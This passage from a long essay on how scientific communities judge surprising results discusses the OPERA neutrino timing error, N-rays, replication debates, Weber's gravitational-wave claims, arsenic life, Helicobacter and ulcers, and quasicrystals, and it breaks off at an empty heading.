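During the winter shutdown, the team measured the delay in the fibre that carried the time signal from a GPS receiver on the surface to the master clock underground. It was about 73 nanoseconds longer than in 2006 and 2007. They traced the difference to an optical connector that was not plugged in properly. Less light got through, so the electrical signal at the other end built up more slowly and reached the clock late. The clock therefore ran behind and stamped each neutrino with too early a time. When they reconnected the fibre, the delay returned to its old value.

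They also found that the master clock's oscillator ran fast by 0.124 parts in a million. The system reset itself every 0.6 seconds, so the error could reach about 74 nanoseconds (0.6 × 0.124 millionths of a second) before each reset. This error made the neutrinos look late, which partly offset the effect of the loose connector. After correcting both faults, Adam and colleagues revised the head start from 60.7 to 6.5 nanoseconds, well within the uncertainty. The short pulses now gave −1.9 ± 3.7 nanoseconds.

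Meanwhile, physicists at ICARUS, another detector in the same laboratory, had timed neutrinos from the same short pulses with their own timing system. In March 2012 they reported seven neutrinos, all consistent with the speed of light. These were stronger evidence than OPERA's 16,000, which had been timed with a faulty clock. In June CERN presented new results from four experiments at Gran Sasso, including OPERA. All four were consistent with the speed of light, which Bertolucci said was "what we all expected deep down".

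### Rays that needed no prism

The third episode is a discovery that many people had confirmed. In early 1903 René Blondlot, a well-known physicist in Nancy, France, announced a new kind of radiation that he called N-rays. They were supposed to make faint sparks and glowing screens slightly brighter, and observers judged the change by eye in a dark room. Soon nearly everything seemed to emit them. Tes' *Historic Blunders* mentions wrapped bricks as an especially good source and says loud noises were thought to disperse the rays. Dozens of scientists reported seeing them, including the physicist Jean Becquerel.

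Others saw nothing. In 1904 *Nature* arranged for the American physicist Robert Wood to visit Blondlot's laboratory. Blondlot believed that a prism spread the rays into a spectrum, with bright and dark lines less than a tenth of a millimetre apart, and he located the lines by moving a thin phosphorescent strip across the beam. Wood could see no change in the strip's brightness, so he quietly removed the prism in the dark. He reported in a letter to *Nature*, quoted in Kook Science's *N ray*, that this didn't seem to affect where the observers found the lines.

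This test distinguished between the two explanations about as well as any test could. If the prism was bending real rays, removing it should have moved the lines or made them disappear. If the observers were seeing what they expected to see, and didn't know the prism was gone, they should have kept reporting the lines in the same places. The dozens of earlier confirmations couldn't distinguish between the explanations, because observers who knew where the lines should be would have reported them there either way.

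Wood's other tests varied in value. He asked the experimenter and his assistant to work out from the screen whether the prism's edge pointed left or right, and they were wrong in all three trials. They blamed fatigue. That may have been true, and people who were guessing would get all three wrong one time in eight, so this result proves little on its own. A better test involved a steel file, which was supposed to emit N-rays that sharpened a person's sight when held near their eyes. The Skeptic's *The Blondlot Bombshell* describes how Wood secretly replaced the file with a ruler made of wood, one of the few materials thought not to emit the rays, and the subject still reported the improvement.

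APS's *September 1904* dates Wood's letter to 22 September, and interest in N-rays collapsed soon afterwards. Wood was hardly the only sceptic. MIT Libraries (2011) notes that many scientists had already repeated Blondlot's experiments and failed to detect the rays. In Berlin, Heinrich Rubens reportedly spent two weeks trying at the request of Kaiser Wilhelm II. These failures were ambiguous, because Blondlot's supporters could say that the doubters' eyes weren't sensitive enough. Wood's trick of removing the prism answered that objection, because it tested people who said they *could* see the rays, using Blondlot's own apparatus. Blondlot also had photographs, which the prism test alone didn't explain, but the other laboratories' failures gave people reason to doubt those too.

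### What made the difference

| | Mirror symmetry, 1957 | Speed of light, 2011 | N-rays, 1904 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted or confirmed claim | The weak interaction treats left and right alike | Nothing travels faster than light | A new radiation exists |
| Earlier tests of that claim | None that anyone recognised | Many, with no failure | Dozens of sightings by eye, and many failures |
| Could a hidden fault explain the new result? | Unlikely, since the effect vanished when the cobalt warmed | Yes, through any unnoticed delay | Unlikely, since Wood changed only the prism |
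| Other evidence | Agreed, by different methods | Disagreed, using separate clocks | Other laboratories had seen no rays |
| Outcome | Physicists gave up the claim | Physicists kept the claim | Physicists gave up the claim |

In each of these cases, statistical strength mattered less than how surprising the result would have been if the accepted claim were true, allowing for everything that might have gone wrong. The OPERA result was six standard deviations out, while the Chicago measurement that helped to overturn mirror symmetry was only about four, and Wood's test with the prism had no statistics at all. But a 60-nanosecond error in OPERA's long chain of cables and electronics was much less surprising than an uneven spray of electrons that came and went with the alignment of the nuclei would have been if mirror symmetry held.

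The outcome also depended on how much evidence supported the old claim. If Wu's team had been the only one to report a violation, physicists would probably still have taken it very seriously, because there was no contrary evidence to explain away. Equally good evidence against relativity would have had to be weighed against a century of successful tests. Physicists therefore had good reason to be slower to accept the 2011 result against relativity than Wu's result in 1957.

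The OPERA team found the fault in their experiment, but physicists can reject a result without finding one. Franklin (1999), in *The Roles of Experiment*, describes the search for a "fifth force", a small correction to Newton's law of gravity that Ephraim Fischbach and colleagues proposed in 1986. Peter Thieberger floated a hollow copper sphere in a tank of water near the edge of a cliff in New Jersey, and it drifted away from the cliff at 4.7 millimetres an hour, as it would if the force existed. A group at the University of Washington looked for the force with a pendulum that twists on a fibre and found nothing. Both experiments seemed sound, and physicists waited instead of choosing between them. Other groups repeated the pendulum experiment in other places and with other materials, and an Italian group built a floating apparatus like Thieberger's. None of them found a fifth force. Nobody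 has explained why Thieberger's sphere moved, but Franklin thinks physicists were right to treat the negative results as conclusive.

That seems reasonable but carries some risk, because the lopsided electron scattering that Cox and Chase saw was also an unexplained anomaly, and it was real. Several groups followed up Thieberger's result within a few years, whereas physicists returned to experiments like Cox's only decades later and understood what he had seen only after parity conservation was overturned.

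## What replication and scrutiny add

Peter Thieberger's drifting sphere seemed to be evidence of a fifth force, but other groups found none. Physicists could have had either of two reasons to trust those groups' results over his. One is that scientists shouldn't accept any effect until other people can reproduce it, a standard Thieberger's effect never met. The other is that each failed attempt to reproduce it was evidence against a fifth force, and together these attempts outweighed his evidence.

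### Popper's reproducible effects

Karl Popper thought one black swan could refute a theory, but he also wrote in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* that "non-reproducible single occurrences are of no significance to science". In his view, scientists should give up a theory only when they have found an effect that contradicts it and that they can reproduce. An isolated reading may be a coincidence or a mistake, and other people have no way to check it. Popper required that anyone with the right training *could* test a result, so a result can meet this requirement before anybody has repeated it.

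Popper's demand that results be repeatable seems too strict for events that happen once. Nobody can repeat the supernova of 1987, yet physicists accepted that its neutrinos had reached the Earth because detectors in different countries had registered them at about the same time. They didn't wait for another such supernova, although Popper could reply that they can check the next one. The separate detectors made it unlikely that one faulty instrument was to blame, which is much of what repetition achieves in a laboratory. Repetition therefore seems to be one source of evidence among several, and its value depends on which errors it can rule out.

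### Repeating a procedure and retesting a claim

In *What is replication?*, Nosek and Errington (2020) define a replication as a study for which researchers would treat any outcome as evidence for or against an earlier claim. They call the definition most people would give, repeating a study's procedure to see whether the result comes back, intuitive and easy to apply but incorrect.

No repetition of a study is exact. Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, give the example of a 2009 American study that showed its participants President Obama. Someone repeating it today could use Obama again, the current president, or the leader of the participants' country. The right choice depends on what the original claim was about.

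Under Nosek and Errington's definition, a test that uses a completely different method can also be a replication, provided that researchers are prepared to count a failure as evidence against the claim. Otherwise they could treat a success as confirmation and blame a failure on the change of method.

The philosopher Edouard Machery defines replication differently. In *What Is a Replication?* (2020), he says that experimenters treat some parts of an experiment as fixed and others as samples from a larger population. Replicating the experiment means drawing new samples while keeping the fixed parts the same. Suppose a psychologist finds that coffee shortens the reaction times of 50 students. Testing coffee on 50 other students would be a replication. Testing tea would be a new experiment, unless she had chosen coffee as a sample of caffeinated drinks. Machery concludes that replications assess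 only whether an experiment is reliable, and that "conceptual replication", the psychologists' term for testing a claim by another method, is a confused idea.

Fletcher, Jones and Rothman (2021), in *Discussion: What Is a Replication?*, find Machery's account too restrictive about what one can generalise from a replication. They also think he overlooks a dispute about values and money, which arises because a laboratory that spends a year repeating an old procedure can't spend that year on a new one.

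The two sorts of test catch different errors. Repeating a drug trial with leftover pills can rule out a fluke, but not a mislabelled batch. *Epistemic Functions of Replicability in Experimental Sciences* defends the view that replications are always beneficial because they always add evidence. A successful repetition does make a statistical accident very unlikely, which helps most when the original study was small. But evidence that a result is repeatable isn't always evidence for the claim the result was supposed to support, as the forty studies confirming 48 chromosomes showed.

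### Fields where repetition tells less

Suppose people solve puzzles better after hearing a Mozart sonata. Anyone who wants to repeat this has to decide whether the "same" experiment requires that sonata, any Mozart or any cheerful music. Uljana Feest (2018), in *Why Replication is Overrated*, argues that every experiment involves such judgments about what counts as the same kind of thing, and that research in psychology often consists of finding out whether those judgments are right. Feest (2019) therefore thinks that low replication rates are not very surprising and that more rigid copying won't fix them. *The Role of Replication Studies in Theory Building* adds that psychologists need a lot of theory before they can design a good replication, and that even a good one does little for the theory.

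But if a close replication with the same sonata and puzzles finds no effect, there may be nothing to theorise about. Psychologists would want to know that before spending years studying whether the key or the tempo mattered. Feest shows that repetition isn't enough, but not that it's overrated.

The philosopher Sabina Leonelli argued in 2018 that the importance of reproducibility depends on how much control researchers have over what they study. It matters a lot in a standardised clinical trial. An archaeologist, however, destroys part of a site by digging it up, and an anthropologist who lives with a community for a year expects a colleague to notice different things. Readers of such research need a careful record of what the researchers did and who they were. *Rinse and repeat* (2019) makes a similar case about parts of the humanities. This seems right, but readers should also be less confident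 in work that nobody can repeat, because one way of finding its mistakes is missing.

### Weber's bars and the experimenter's regress

The British sociologist Harry Collins found a difficulty with replication even in physics, where it ought to work best. In 1969 Joseph Weber of the University of Maryland announced that he had detected gravitational waves, the ripples in space that Einstein's theory of gravity predicts. His detectors were heavy aluminium bars, one in Maryland and another near Chicago. A passing wave should make both vibrate at once, by less than the width of an atomic nucleus. Weber found that the bars' records jumped at the same time more often than chance would explain, and that the excess disappeared when he compared one record with a delayed copy of the other.

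By the mid-1970s several groups had built bars of their own and found nothing. Weber could say that their detectors weren't good enough, and Collins thought repetition alone could not settle the matter. He called the problem the experimenter's regress:

1. To find out whether waves of this strength reach the Earth, physicists need a good detector.
2. A good detector is one that gives the right result.
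3. The right result is a signal if the waves are there, and no signal if they aren't.
4. So to know which detectors are good, physicists must already know whether the waves are there.

Collins contrasted this with a type of laser he had also studied, whose builders could tell it worked because it burned things. The gravitational-wave physicists had no such test, and when Collins interviewed them, they disagreed about whose experiments were any good. He concluded that something besides the experiments must have ended the dispute, such as the physicists' reputations, rhetoric and prior beliefs.

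Allan Franklin, a physicist and historian of experiments, replied that Weber's critics did have a test. They sent electrical pulses of known energy into their bars and checked that the equipment registered them, so they could show that a detector worked without knowing whether there were any gravitational waves. Weber admitted that the critics' way of analysing the data picked out these pulses better than his own, but he answered that real waves might have a different shape, which his method would catch. The critics then ran his method on their own data and still found nothing.

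Franklin also described mistakes in Weber's analysis. A programming error had produced some of Weber's coincidences. Weber also reported coincidences between his detector and another group's after a time-zone mix-up led him to compare records made more than four hours apart. No wave could have caused those coincidences, so Weber, like the N-ray observers, had reported a signal where there couldn't have been one.

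The regress is circular only if the disputed result is the only test of a detector. Calibration was another test, imperfect but independent of the dispute. Collins could fairly say that it involves an assumption too, because nobody had a known gravitational wave to compare with the electrical pulses. But the time-zone mistake counted against Weber whether or not gravitational waves existed. Gravitational waves do exist, but the ones that the LIGO detectors in Louisiana and Washington state recorded in 2015 were far too weak for Weber's bars to have detected.

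Richard Garwin, who had helped to overturn mirror symmetry in 1957, was one of Weber's most forceful critics. His harsh attacks may well have hastened the end of the dispute, as Collins thought, but that doesn't weaken the evidence Garwin cited.

### Repeating studies by the hundred

Most published results never get this much attention. Since about 2010, researchers have tried to find out how many could be replicated. In the best-known early attempt, 270 researchers repeated 100 psychology studies from three journals and published the results in 2015. Of the original studies, 97% had reported a statistically significant effect, meaning one that chance alone would produce less than once in 20 tries. Only 36% of the repetitions did, and their effects were about half as large on average.

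In 2025 the Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative reported on an effort by more than 50 laboratories to repeat experiments from Brazilian biomedical papers, using cells and rodents. The laboratories completed 143 repetitions, but an independent committee accepted only 97 of them, covering 47 experiments, as valid tests. Depending on the criterion, between 15% and 45% of those experiments replicated.

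SCORE, a programme funded by the US defence research agency DARPA, began in 2019 and published its main results in 2026. According to the Center for Open Science, it evaluated 3,900 claims from the social and behavioural sciences with 865 collaborators. When researchers reran the original analysis on the original data, they got precisely the same answer for only about half of the claims they checked. This check can reveal calculation errors, but not a misleading sample.

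Tyner and colleagues tried to replicate 274 positive claims from 164 papers, published between 2009 and 2018 in 54 journals. They used the original materials where they could, had other researchers review each plan in advance, and either collected new data or used existing data that the original study hadn't. They found a significant effect in the original direction for 55% of the claims and, counting each paper once, 49% of the papers. The typical effect was a correlation of 0.25 in the original studies and 0.10 in the replications. Rates varied from 42.5% in economics to 63.1% in education, but there were only 13 education papers, so that rate is quite uncertain.

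The 49% also depends on what counts as success. Tyner and colleagues tried 13 measures and got rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. The highest came from pooling the old data with the new, so the original result counted toward its own replication. The lowest came from checking whether the original effect lay within the new study's margin of error, a test that a replication can fail by finding a larger effect than the original.

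Some of the shrinkage was to be expected, because the researchers chose only positive results, and a small study is more likely to get one when luck has exaggerated the effect. The sample also wasn't perfectly random, since each study needed volunteers willing and able to repeat it. These were claims from individual papers, and publication falls far short of consensus, so the results don't show that half of what social scientists agree on is false.

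### One failed replication

A typical SCORE replication had a 99.6% chance of finding a significant effect if the effect was as large as the original study had reported, so it had only a 0.4% chance of failing. If there was no effect, it had a 97.5% chance of failing, because one result in 40 would still be significant in the right direction by chance. The likelihood ratio for a failure is therefore 97.5/0.4, or about 240, which is strong evidence against an effect of the reported size.

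But the effect might be real and so small that the replication had only an even chance of detecting it. The ratio would then be 97.5/50, or about 2, which is hardly any evidence that the effect doesn't exist. These ratios also hold only if the second team made no mistakes and no difference between the studies affected the result. Tyner and colleagues say that a single failed replication doesn't justify concluding that the original research was wrong. They also say that a single success doesn't show it was right, since both studies may share a faulty measure.

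### Life on arsenic

In December 2010, Felisa Wolfe-Simon and 11 colleagues announced in *Science* that a bacterium from California's Mono Lake could grow by using arsenic instead of phosphorus. All known life needs phosphorus, which forms part of the backbone of DNA. Arsenic is chemically similar, which is one reason it is poisonous, but its bonds tend to break quickly in water.

The team had grown the bacterium, GFAJ-1, in a liquid with plenty of arsenate (an arsenic compound that resembles phosphate) and no added phosphate. It multiplied, but not when they left out the arsenate too. They also found arsenic in samples of its DNA and estimated that it had replaced about 4% of the phosphorus. NASA, which had helped fund the work, held a press conference.

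Two days after publication, Rosie Redfield, a microbiologist at the University of British Columbia, posted a long criticism, *Arsenic-associated bacteria (NASA's claims)* (2010), on her blog RRResearch. The ingredients of the team's growth medium contained traces of phosphate, and she calculated how many bacteria these could support. Each millilitre held about 1.9 million billion phosphorus atoms. If a starved cell needs about 20 million, that was enough for some 95 million cells, and the team had counted only 20 to 30 million. So the bacteria could have been living on phosphorus.

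Redfield also thought the team hadn't cleaned the DNA properly, leaving arsenate from the liquid stuck to it. The team could have tested this by mixing ordinary bacteria with arsenate and putting them through the same steps. Redfield's readers checked her work too. One corrected her figure for how fast the bacteria doubled, and she later fixed a misplaced decimal point in the phosphorus calculation.

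*Science* delayed the printed version until June 2011, when it appeared with eight critical comments and a reply. In that reply, *Response to Comments on "A Bacterium That Can Grow Using Arsenic Instead of Phosphorus"*, Wolfe-Simon, Blum and colleagues (2011) had a good answer to the point about trace phosphate. Every batch of liquid contained the same traces, yet the bacteria grew only when the team added arsenate. The team conceded that none of its six lines of evidence was sufficient alone, but saw no plausible alternative that fitted them all.

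Several lines of evidence are stronger than one only if each bears on the disputed claim. The team thought their X-ray measurements were the strongest evidence that arsenic was in the DNA, but the measurements came from whole cells. They might show that arsenic was bound to something, but not that it was part of the DNA.

Redfield joined a group that tested the claim on bacteria supplied by Wolfe-Simon's colleagues. *Absence of detectable arsenate in DNA from arsenate-grown GFAJ-1 cells* (Reaves, Sinha and colleagues, 2012) reports that the group could not repeat the original growth. The bacterium didn't grow in the published recipe, with or without phosphate, until they added a nutrient such as the amino acid glutamate. It then grew equally well with or without arsenate. They suggested that the original team's arsenate had contained an impurity that did the same job as the glutamate, but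 they never found out whether it had.

This allowed the original team to raise the kind of objection that Collins described. One member, Ariel Anbar, later said that the 2012 studies had not faithfully reproduced their conditions. But Reaves and colleagues had also tested the DNA in another way. They washed it with water, which removed most of the arsenate, then cut it into its smallest units and weighed these in a mass spectrometer calibrated with known amounts of arsenate. If arsenic had replaced 4% of the phosphorus, the richest sample should have given a signal of about 122,000 counts. It gave 373, and plain water gave 329. DNA held together by arsenic should also have fallen apart in storage, but theirs was intact after two months.

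A group in Zurich tested the growth claim by removing nearly all the phosphate. *GFAJ-1 is an arsenate-resistant, phosphate-dependent organism* (2012) reports that the bacterium grew with plenty of arsenate and very little phosphate, but stopped growing when the phosphate fell below about a tenth of the trace level in the original experiment. The group found a few sugars containing arsenic, but showed that these formed without living cells.

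Within two days, Redfield had shown without doing an experiment that the evidence didn't support the claim. But the claim might still have been true, and it took the tests of 2012 to show that it was almost certainly false. Researchers went on to study how the bacterium survives. Scientific American's *Controversial "Arsenic Life" Bacterium Prefers Phosphorus After All* describes work showing that the proteins that carry phosphate into such cells are good at distinguishing it from arsenate. *Signature Arsenic Detoxification Pathways in Halomonas sp. Strain GFAJ-1* treats the original claim as refuted and identifies genes that protect the bacterium against arsenic.

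### A retraction 15 years late

In July 2025 *Science* retracted the paper. Its publisher had said in 2012 that a correction should ideally come from the authors, according to Science News' *Arsenic-based life gets even more toxic*. Holden Thorp, the editor, accused no one of misconduct. He explained that the journal had expanded its standards and would now retract a paper whose experiments don't support its key conclusions, even without fraud.

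All the surviving authors objected. In a letter reproduced in *Science finally retracts the 2010 "arsenic life" paper by Felisa Wolfe-Simon* (Why Evolution Is True, 2025), ten of them stood by their data and called disputes about conclusions "a normal part of the process of science". They also had a fair complaint about procedure, because the editors blamed contamination in a blog post but not in the retraction notice. Anbar told Retraction Watch (*After 15 years of controversy, Science retracts 'arsenic life' paper*, 2025) that the authors saw the post only when a reporter sent it to them, and that they had answered the contamination claim in 2011.

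Critics of the original claim were divided over the retraction. Redfield wanted the paper retracted so that it wouldn't mislead newcomers. Bruce Alberts, who edited *Science* when the paper appeared, asked why the authors hadn't done the obvious experiments in the years since. But the chemist Steven Benner, who had criticised the claim at NASA's press conference, opposed the retraction, according to The Scientist's *Retraction of Controversial Arsenic-Life Paper Stirs Debate Among Scientists*.

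The retraction changed the label on the paper, which mainly helps people who come across it without knowing its history. It had no effect on what the bacterium's DNA is made of, and it added no evidence, because the editors relied on the comments of 2011 and the experiments of 2012. It didn't change what microbiologists accepted either, since they had never accepted the claim and most had thought the question closed for more than a decade.

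Those readers do need some warning, since the paper has more than 300 citations and journalists were still asking *Science* about it. But papers with invented data are also labeled "retracted", so readers can't tell from the label what went wrong. The biologist who writes Why Evolution Is True proposed a note beside the paper saying that others couldn't reproduce the results. With links to the two studies from 2012, readers would have learned more from such a note than from the label, and the authors would have had less reason to feel accused.

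## How lone critics won over their fields: ulcers, quasicrystals and continental drift

Microbiologists never accepted the claim about arsenic in DNA, and they were right. Gastroenterologists were just as dismissive when two Australian doctors said that bacteria cause ulcers. Many crystallographers similarly dismissed the report of a crystal with fivefold symmetry, and most American geologists dismissed the idea that continents move. These last three groups were wrong, and they took between about three and fifty-five years to change their minds.

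### How doctors lost interest in bacteria

A peptic ulcer is an open sore in the lining of the stomach or of the duodenum, the part of the intestine just below it. In the early 1980s most specialists blamed excess acid, and they had good evidence. According to the medical blog Science-Based Medicine, treatments that neutralised or suppressed acid healed more than 90% of ulcers, against about 30% for a placebo. The ulcers usually came back when patients stopped the treatment, but another course healed them again. Doctors had also been taught as students that bacteria don't grow in the stomach.

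In 1954 the American gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer reported finding no bacteria in the stomach linings of 1,180 people, about a fifth of them healthy. The usual story is that this study alone settled whether bacteria live in the stomach. Boaz Miller relies on it in his account of the ulcer consensus, and philosophers who build computer models of how misleading results spread among scientists have often used it as an example.

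Palmer must have missed the bacteria, and historians disagree about why. Šešelja and Straßer blame his stain, which shows tissue structure very well but these bacteria poorly (*Heuristic Reevaluation of the Bacterial Hypothesis of Peptic Ulcer Disease*). Berche blames the delay before Palmer's samples were analysed (*John Lykoudis, un pionnier oublié*, 2021). Both could be right, since bacteria can disappear from tissue that isn't preserved quickly, and the wrong stain would hide many of the rest.

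The larger problem with the story is that hardly anyone was studying bacteria as a cause of ulcers before Palmer. In *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021) searched 162 English-language papers on the causes of ulcers from 1943 to 1953. Only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, and only one discussed them in any detail, while 145 contained the word "acid" or a word built from it. The search covered one database and one language, so there may have been more interest elsewhere. But English-speaking doctors had already dropped this line of research, so Palmer can't have done much to end it.

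Doctors had several reasons for dropping the idea that bacteria caused ulcers. In the 1910s Edward Rosenow had argued that streptococci from infected teeth and tonsils were to blame. Other researchers couldn't reproduce his results, and his treatment, removing every source of infection, was dangerous and impractical. The surgeon Lester Dragstedt then showed that strong acid alone could cause ulcers. In 1943 he introduced an operation to cut the nerve that controls acid secretion, and it worked. Ulcers also became so common among soldiers in the Second World War that many doctors suspected stress. None of this showed that bacteria were harmless, but it gave doctors more promising explanations and treatments to pursue.

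In 1940, Boston researchers Stone Freedberg and Louis Barron found spiral bacteria in ulcer patients and stressed that a silver stain was needed to see them. Palmer cited their paper but used a different stain.

### A hundred patients and one volunteer

In June 1979 Robin Warren, a pathologist at Royal Perth Hospital, noticed a thin blue line on the surface of a stomach sample and thought it consisted of bacteria. His colleagues couldn't see them until he used a silver stain. In his Nobel lecture, *Helicobacter*, Warren (2005) gives much of the credit to the flexible endoscope, a tube that let doctors take small pieces of living stomach and preserve them at once. He eventually found the bacteria in about a third of such samples. Doctors asked him why nobody had described them before if they were really there. People had described them many times over the previous hundred years, mostly in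 animals, but neither Warren nor the doctors knew it.

Barry Marshall, a trainee who needed a research project, joined Robin Warren in 1981. The next year they studied 100 patients referred for endoscopy. According to the philosopher Paul Thagard in *Ulcers and Bacteria II* (1997), they took the precaution of having separate departments code the questionnaires, endoscopy reports and laboratory results, and nobody knew a patient's full results until the statistician had all the data.

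All 13 patients with a duodenal ulcer had the bacterium, later named *Helicobacter pylori*. If six in ten patients carried it whether or not they had an ulcer, the chance that all 13 would carry it is 0.6¹³, or about 1 in 770. The association was therefore probably real, but the bacteria might have moved into stomachs that were already damaged. Marshall and Warren wrote in 1984 that a study of this kind couldn't prove cause and effect.

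The Australian Gastroenterology Society accepted 59 of the 67 submissions for its 1983 meeting but rejected Marshall's. *Ulcers and Bacteria I* (Thagard, 1997) quotes Martin Blaser, an infectious-disease specialist who heard Marshall speak that year and thought the talk was "the most preposterous thing I'd ever heard". The editors of *The Lancet* wanted to publish the full study but, according to Warren, couldn't find a reviewer who believed it. Marshall and Warren turned to Martin Skirrow, a British microbiologist who had chaired a conference where Marshall spoke. Skirrow told the journal that his laboratory had repeated the work with similar results, and it printed the paper unaltered.

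In 1984 Marshall tried to show that the bacterium could cause disease. After an endoscopy had found his stomach free of it, he drank a three-day-old culture. Within about a week he was vomiting and had foul breath, and samples of his stomach showed bacteria and gastritis, an inflammation of the lining. Thagard gives two versions of what happened next. In one the gastritis cleared up on its own, and in the other Marshall took an antibiotic on the fourteenth day. He did not get an ulcer in either version. The experiment was good evidence that the bacterium can inflame a healthy stomach, which counts against the idea that it only settles in damaged ones. It did not establish what causes ulcers, though people who retell the story often forget this.

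### The trials that persuaded gastroenterologists

If bacteria cause ulcers, killing them should stop the ulcers from coming back. Marshall, Warren and seven colleagues tested this on 100 patients who had both a duodenal ulcer and the bacterium. They gave each patient either bismuth or the acid-reducing drug cimetidine, along with either an antibiotic or a placebo, and chose the combination at random. They published the results in 1988:

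| | Bacterium gone | Bacterium still present |
|---|---|---|
| Ulcer healed after 10 weeks | 92% | 61% |
| Ulcer back within 12 months | 21% | 84% |

These figures are less conclusive than they look, because the researchers assigned the drugs at random but couldn't assign who would get rid of the bacterium. The antibiotic with bismuth cleared the infection in 20 of 27 patients, by far the best result of any combination. Critics suggested that bismuth might heal ulcers in some other way, perhaps by protecting the stomach lining. Bismuth also darkens the stools, so patients could guess what they were taking.

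Austrian researchers answered the objection in 1993 by leaving out the bismuth. They gave patients an acid-reducing drug either alone or with two antibiotics. About 85% of the ulcers came back in patients who took the drug alone, compared with only a few per cent in those who also took the antibiotics. Excess acid alone seems unlikely to explain so large a difference.

NIH's *Helicobacter Pylori in Peptic Ulcer Disease* (1994), an expert panel's statement, recommended antibiotics for every ulcer patient who had the infection. The panel was more cautious about causation, which it said was harder to establish for ulcers than for gastritis because there was no animal model and most infected people never get an ulcer. It regarded the drop in ulcer recurrences after treatment as the strongest evidence that the infection played a causal role. Patients could benefit from the panel's advice before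 researchers knew why only some infected people fall ill.

A few sceptics held out. In 1995 John Graham objected in *The Lancet* that nobody had satisfied Koch's postulates, the traditional test of whether a microbe causes a disease, which requires researchers to produce the disease by transferring the microbe to a healthy animal or person. Thagard answers that satisfying the postulates is one of several good ways to show causation. Robert Koch correctly identified the cause of cholera even though he couldn't give the disease to animals. Curing a disease by killing the microbe also tests whether the microbe causes it.

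The acid theorists were partly right too. In a Dutch trial, antibiotics and bismuth cured 83% of patients, and adding an acid-reducing drug raised this to 98%. Aspirin and similar painkillers cause a sizable share of stomach ulcers without a bacterial infection. But *H. pylori* causes most peptic ulcers in developed countries, according to Hektoen International, a journal of medicine and the humanities.

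About eleven years passed between Marshall and Warren's first letters to *The Lancet* and the NIH statement. Nobody published a large trial showing that ulcer patients did better without the bacterium in the first five years. Thagard calls the evidence of the mid-1980s meagre, and says that even interested gastroenterologists disliked hearing Marshall push the claim so hard with so little support. Walter Peterson, one of the sceptics, told Good Morning America that Marshall "came across as a zealot" and called Peterson and his colleagues the "Acid Mafia". It was reasonable then to doubt that the bacteria caused ulcers, but not that they existed, since anyone with a silver stain could look, and microbiologists did so years before most gastroenterologists took the matter seriously. Blaser, who had found the bacterium preposterous, became a leading researcher on it.

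### The Greek doctor who was probably right

John Lykoudis, a family doctor in the small Greek town of Missolonghi, had reached a similar conclusion 25 years earlier. He had suffered from a bleeding ulcer since 1951. In 1958 he treated himself with antibiotics, recovered, and concluded that ulcers were infections. He tried different mixtures on his patients and patented one in 1961. The pill, which he called Elgaco, contained an antibiotic, a sulfa drug, two intestinal antiseptics and vitamin A.

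So many people wanted the treatment that he moved to Athens, and he eventually claimed to have treated 30,000 patients. But the *Journal of the American Medical Association* rejected his paper in 1966, the Greek authorities refused to approve the pill, and drug companies didn't want it. In 1968 the Athens Medical Association fined him 4,000 drachmas for distributing and advertising an unapproved medicine. He died in 1980, three years before Marshall and Warren's letters appeared.

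The evidence for Lykoudis's ulcer treatment is weak. His surviving notes don't record how each patient fared, and testimonials are poor evidence because many ulcers heal without effective treatment. If about 30% of ulcers heal on a placebo, a worthless pill given to 30,000 people would still have left about 9,000 of them healed and grateful. Lykoudis ran no controlled trial. He also couldn't say which microbe he was killing, and when officials pressed him, he suggested various known ones without making a strong case for any. His biographers think the pill worked, partly because doctors now know that combinations of antibiotics cure ulcers, a reason nobody could have given in 1966.

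Science-Based Medicine compares him with Nicholas Gonzalez, an American who promoted an implausible cancer treatment. Gonzalez also had devoted patients and trouble with regulators, and he too said he wanted a proper trial. A Greek official in the 1960s would have had difficulty distinguishing the two kinds of doctor by their paperwork.

A trial could have distinguished between them. In 1967 Lykoudis proposed one to the minister of health, in which professors at a state hospital would treat 50 patients with Elgaco and 50 with the usual drugs. He wrote that he could understand their refusal to approve the pill but not "their refusal to test it". His complaint seems fair. The officials had good reasons not to accept his claim, but a trial with 100 patients was still worth running.

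### The pattern that crystals couldn't make

On 8 April 1982, Dan Shechtman, an Israeli materials scientist on leave at the National Bureau of Standards, passed a beam of electrons through a rapidly cooled alloy of aluminium and manganese. The electrons formed rings of ten sharp spots, which he could show to other people without difficulty.

Sharp spots appear when atoms are well ordered over long distances, so crystallographers regarded them as the mark of a crystal. They also defined a crystal as a solid whose atoms form a repeating pattern, like wallpaper in three dimensions. A ring of ten spots meant that the arrangement had fivefold or tenfold symmetry, and a simple argument shows that no repeating pattern can have fivefold symmetry:

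1. Suppose a repeating pattern looks the same after a turn of 72 degrees, a fifth of a full circle, about some point. Because the pattern repeats, it has many such points.
2. Take two of them, A and B, that are as close together as any two such points can be. Call the distance between them 1.
3. Turning the pattern by 72 degrees about A moves B to a new position, which must be another such point. Turning it the other way about B moves A to yet another.
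4. The two new points are 1 − 2 cos 72° apart, which is about 0.38.
5. But no two such points can be closer together than 1, so the pattern can't exist.

The same argument rules out tenfold symmetry but allows twofold, threefold, fourfold and sixfold symmetry. Crystallographers had over a century of experience consistent with the theorem, and X-rays had confirmed it for thousands of substances since 1912. Shechtman's colleagues therefore had a strong reason to look for another explanation. By his account, the head of his group gave him a textbook to read and later asked him to leave the group.

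The obvious alternative was twinning, in which several ordinary crystals grow together at regular angles. Five wedge-shaped crystals arranged like slices of a cake can produce a fivefold pattern. Shechtman had thought of this on the first day. If the spots came from different wedges, electrons from a single spot should form an image of just one wedge, and a narrower beam should give a less symmetrical pattern. He looked for both effects and found neither.

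After Dan Shechtman returned to Israel, Ilan Blech helped him model how the atoms might fit together. A journal rejected their paper in 1984. John Cahn, a senior colleague at the National Bureau of Standards, had at first attributed the diffraction spots to twinned crystals, but he then joined them, as did the French crystallographer Denis Gratias. The four published a shorter version in *Physical Review Letters* that November.

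The theorem about repeating patterns is correct. The mistake was the added assumption that only a repeating pattern can produce sharp spots. In the 1970s the British mathematician Roger Penrose found two tiles that cover a floor in an orderly pattern that never repeats. Alan Mackay, a crystallographer in London, showed in 1982 that such a pattern would produce sharp spots with tenfold symmetry. In Pennsylvania, Dov Levine and Paul Steinhardt had been working out what a solid of this kind would look like. Their prediction appeared a few weeks after Shechtman's paper and matched his spots. They named such solids quasicrystals.

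### Linus Pauling's twins

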